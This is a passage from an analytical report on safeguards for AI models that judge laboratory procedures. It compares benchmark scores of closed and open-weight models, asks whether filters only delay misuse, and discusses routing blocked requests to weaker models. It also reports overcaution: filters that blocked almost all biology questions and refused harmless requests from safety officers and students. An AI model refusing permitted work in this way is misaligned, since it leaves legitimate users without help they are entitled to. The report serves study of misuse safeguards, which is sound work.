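| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
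| Science olympiad questions (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored close to the other models on the science questions. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 4 points on GPQA Diamond, and both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by about 5 points on the olympiad questions, but these differences could be chance. It was far behind on the programming and cyber tests. A newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, did not close the gap in cyber capability. The Decoder reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in a joint test by CAISI and AISI, compared with 76.2% for the leading US models, which CAISI tested with their filters off.

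It is unclear which of these results better predicts how well a model would judge a laboratory procedure. Laboratory procedures are closer in subject to the science questions, but those have short answers. Checking a procedure means following many dependent steps, which is more like the programming work. Models that did well on multiple-choice questions about protocols were much worse at repairing protocols when given no answer options, so near-equal scores on GPQA Diamond are weak evidence that two models would judge procedures equally well.

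### Whether safeguards only delay misuse

SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. On this view, a safeguard on the judge would only delay misuse. SecureBio bases its argument partly on closed models being around four months ahead, which matches Epoch AI's figure for general capability. SecureBio therefore assumes that the gap in biology is similar.

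Meta used related reasoning to justify releasing an open-weight programming model. It compared the model with three other open-weight models and concluded that release was unlikely to add much to the existing risk. That conclusion can be right for each release while the overall risk still rises, because each slightly better model raises the baseline for the next one. Meta also assumed that anyone misusing the model would not be an expert in developing language models, and it did not test what the model could do if retrained for harmful purposes.

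The opposing view is that checking a specialised claim takes specialised knowledge, so a misuser who loses access to the strongest judges can't fully replace them with a slightly weaker model. The earlier studies of judges give this some support. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's agreement with experts was less than half as high on questions it had got wrong as on those it had got right. If the strongest closed models know rare facts that open-weight models don't, the gap between them as judges could be much larger on a specialised question than on a general benchmark. Anthropic relies on a similar idea when it sends blocked requests to Opus 5, since that helps only if a weaker model is substantially less useful to a misuser.

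The evidence for this view is also indirect, because no study covered here has compared open-weight and closed models as judges of the same laboratory procedures. Evaluators could do this fairly easily by giving both kinds of model the harmless protocols that Shao and colleagues used and comparing their precision. If the open-weight judges came within a few points of the closed ones, SecureBio's argument would be much stronger.

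On current evidence, safeguards on the judging model probably reduce the risk only slightly for questions like those in general science benchmarks, where the best open-weight model performs nearly as well as the best closed models. They may reduce it more for questions about rare facts and long procedures, but nobody knows how much.

A delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose a judge becomes useful to a misuser once it accepts fewer than 10% of wrong candidates. If the best protected model reaches that level in January and open-weight models lag by six months, the safeguard keeps a useful judge out of the misuser's reach from January until July, when an open-weight model becomes a substitute. Real judges improve gradually, so the dates would be less sharp, and after July the misuser would still be using a judge about six months behind the best.

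AISI treats the cyber lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to strengthen their systems before others get similar capabilities without safeguards. In biology, a few months may help less, because biological weaknesses take longer to fix than software flaws. The time would be useful mainly for measures that don't depend on the judging model. SecureBio, for example, calls for independent testing of models and common rules on who can use advanced biological capabilities.

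### What safeguards cost people who check procedures for safety

Many people have good reasons to ask a model to check a hazardous procedure. A laboratory safety officer may want to know whether a method releases fumes, and a student may want to find a mistake before an experiment goes wrong. Their requests contain the same kind of material as a misuser's. Checking whether a procedure is safe is different from checking whether it works, since a method can work and still injure its user, but a list of faults may answer both questions.

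Safeguards can block many harmless requests. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 at launch, knowing that most would be harmless. Users reported that some ordinary sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic later adjusted the filters and said that this cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%.

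A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for chats about biology or chemistry. The filters in the original *Constitutional Classifiers* raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations with Claude, which is 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set its filters to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. If 1% of those chats were about biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, the filters would refuse one in ten chats about those subjects.

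SecureBio found that almost every model answered almost all of the 144 harmless prompts, and even the most restrictive answered 75%. But the refused prompts were mostly about subjects closely related to dangerous ones. Someone whose job is to check hazardous procedures works with those subjects every day, so models could refuse their prompts much more often than average.

Sending a blocked request to a weaker model disrupts legitimate work less than refusing it, and may hurt legitimate users less than misusers. Suppose a safety officer checks 1,000 procedures from reliable sources, 900 of them sound. A judge that accepts 80% of sound procedures and 5% of flawed ones would approve 720 sound procedures and 5 flawed ones. A weaker judge that accepts the same share of sound procedures but 30% of flawed ones would approve 30 flawed ones, so the share of approved procedures that are sound would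 fall from 99% to 96%. For a misuser with one correct candidate in ten, that share would fall from 64% to 23%. However, each of the safety officer's 25 extra mistakes could lead to an accident if nobody else reviewed the procedures.

Another option is to give verified users a less restricted model. SecureBio recommends that models answer 149 of its prompts for approved researchers but refuse them for the general public. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports that OpenAI supplies a life-sciences model to vetted partners. This keeps strong judges available to people who can show why they need them and lets developers apply stricter filters to everyone else. But companies now decide for themselves who qualifies, and SecureBio describes the result as uneven, with broad restrictions on some groups of users. Students and small laboratories may find it hardest to get approval, and they are less likely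 to have an experienced colleague who can check a procedure.
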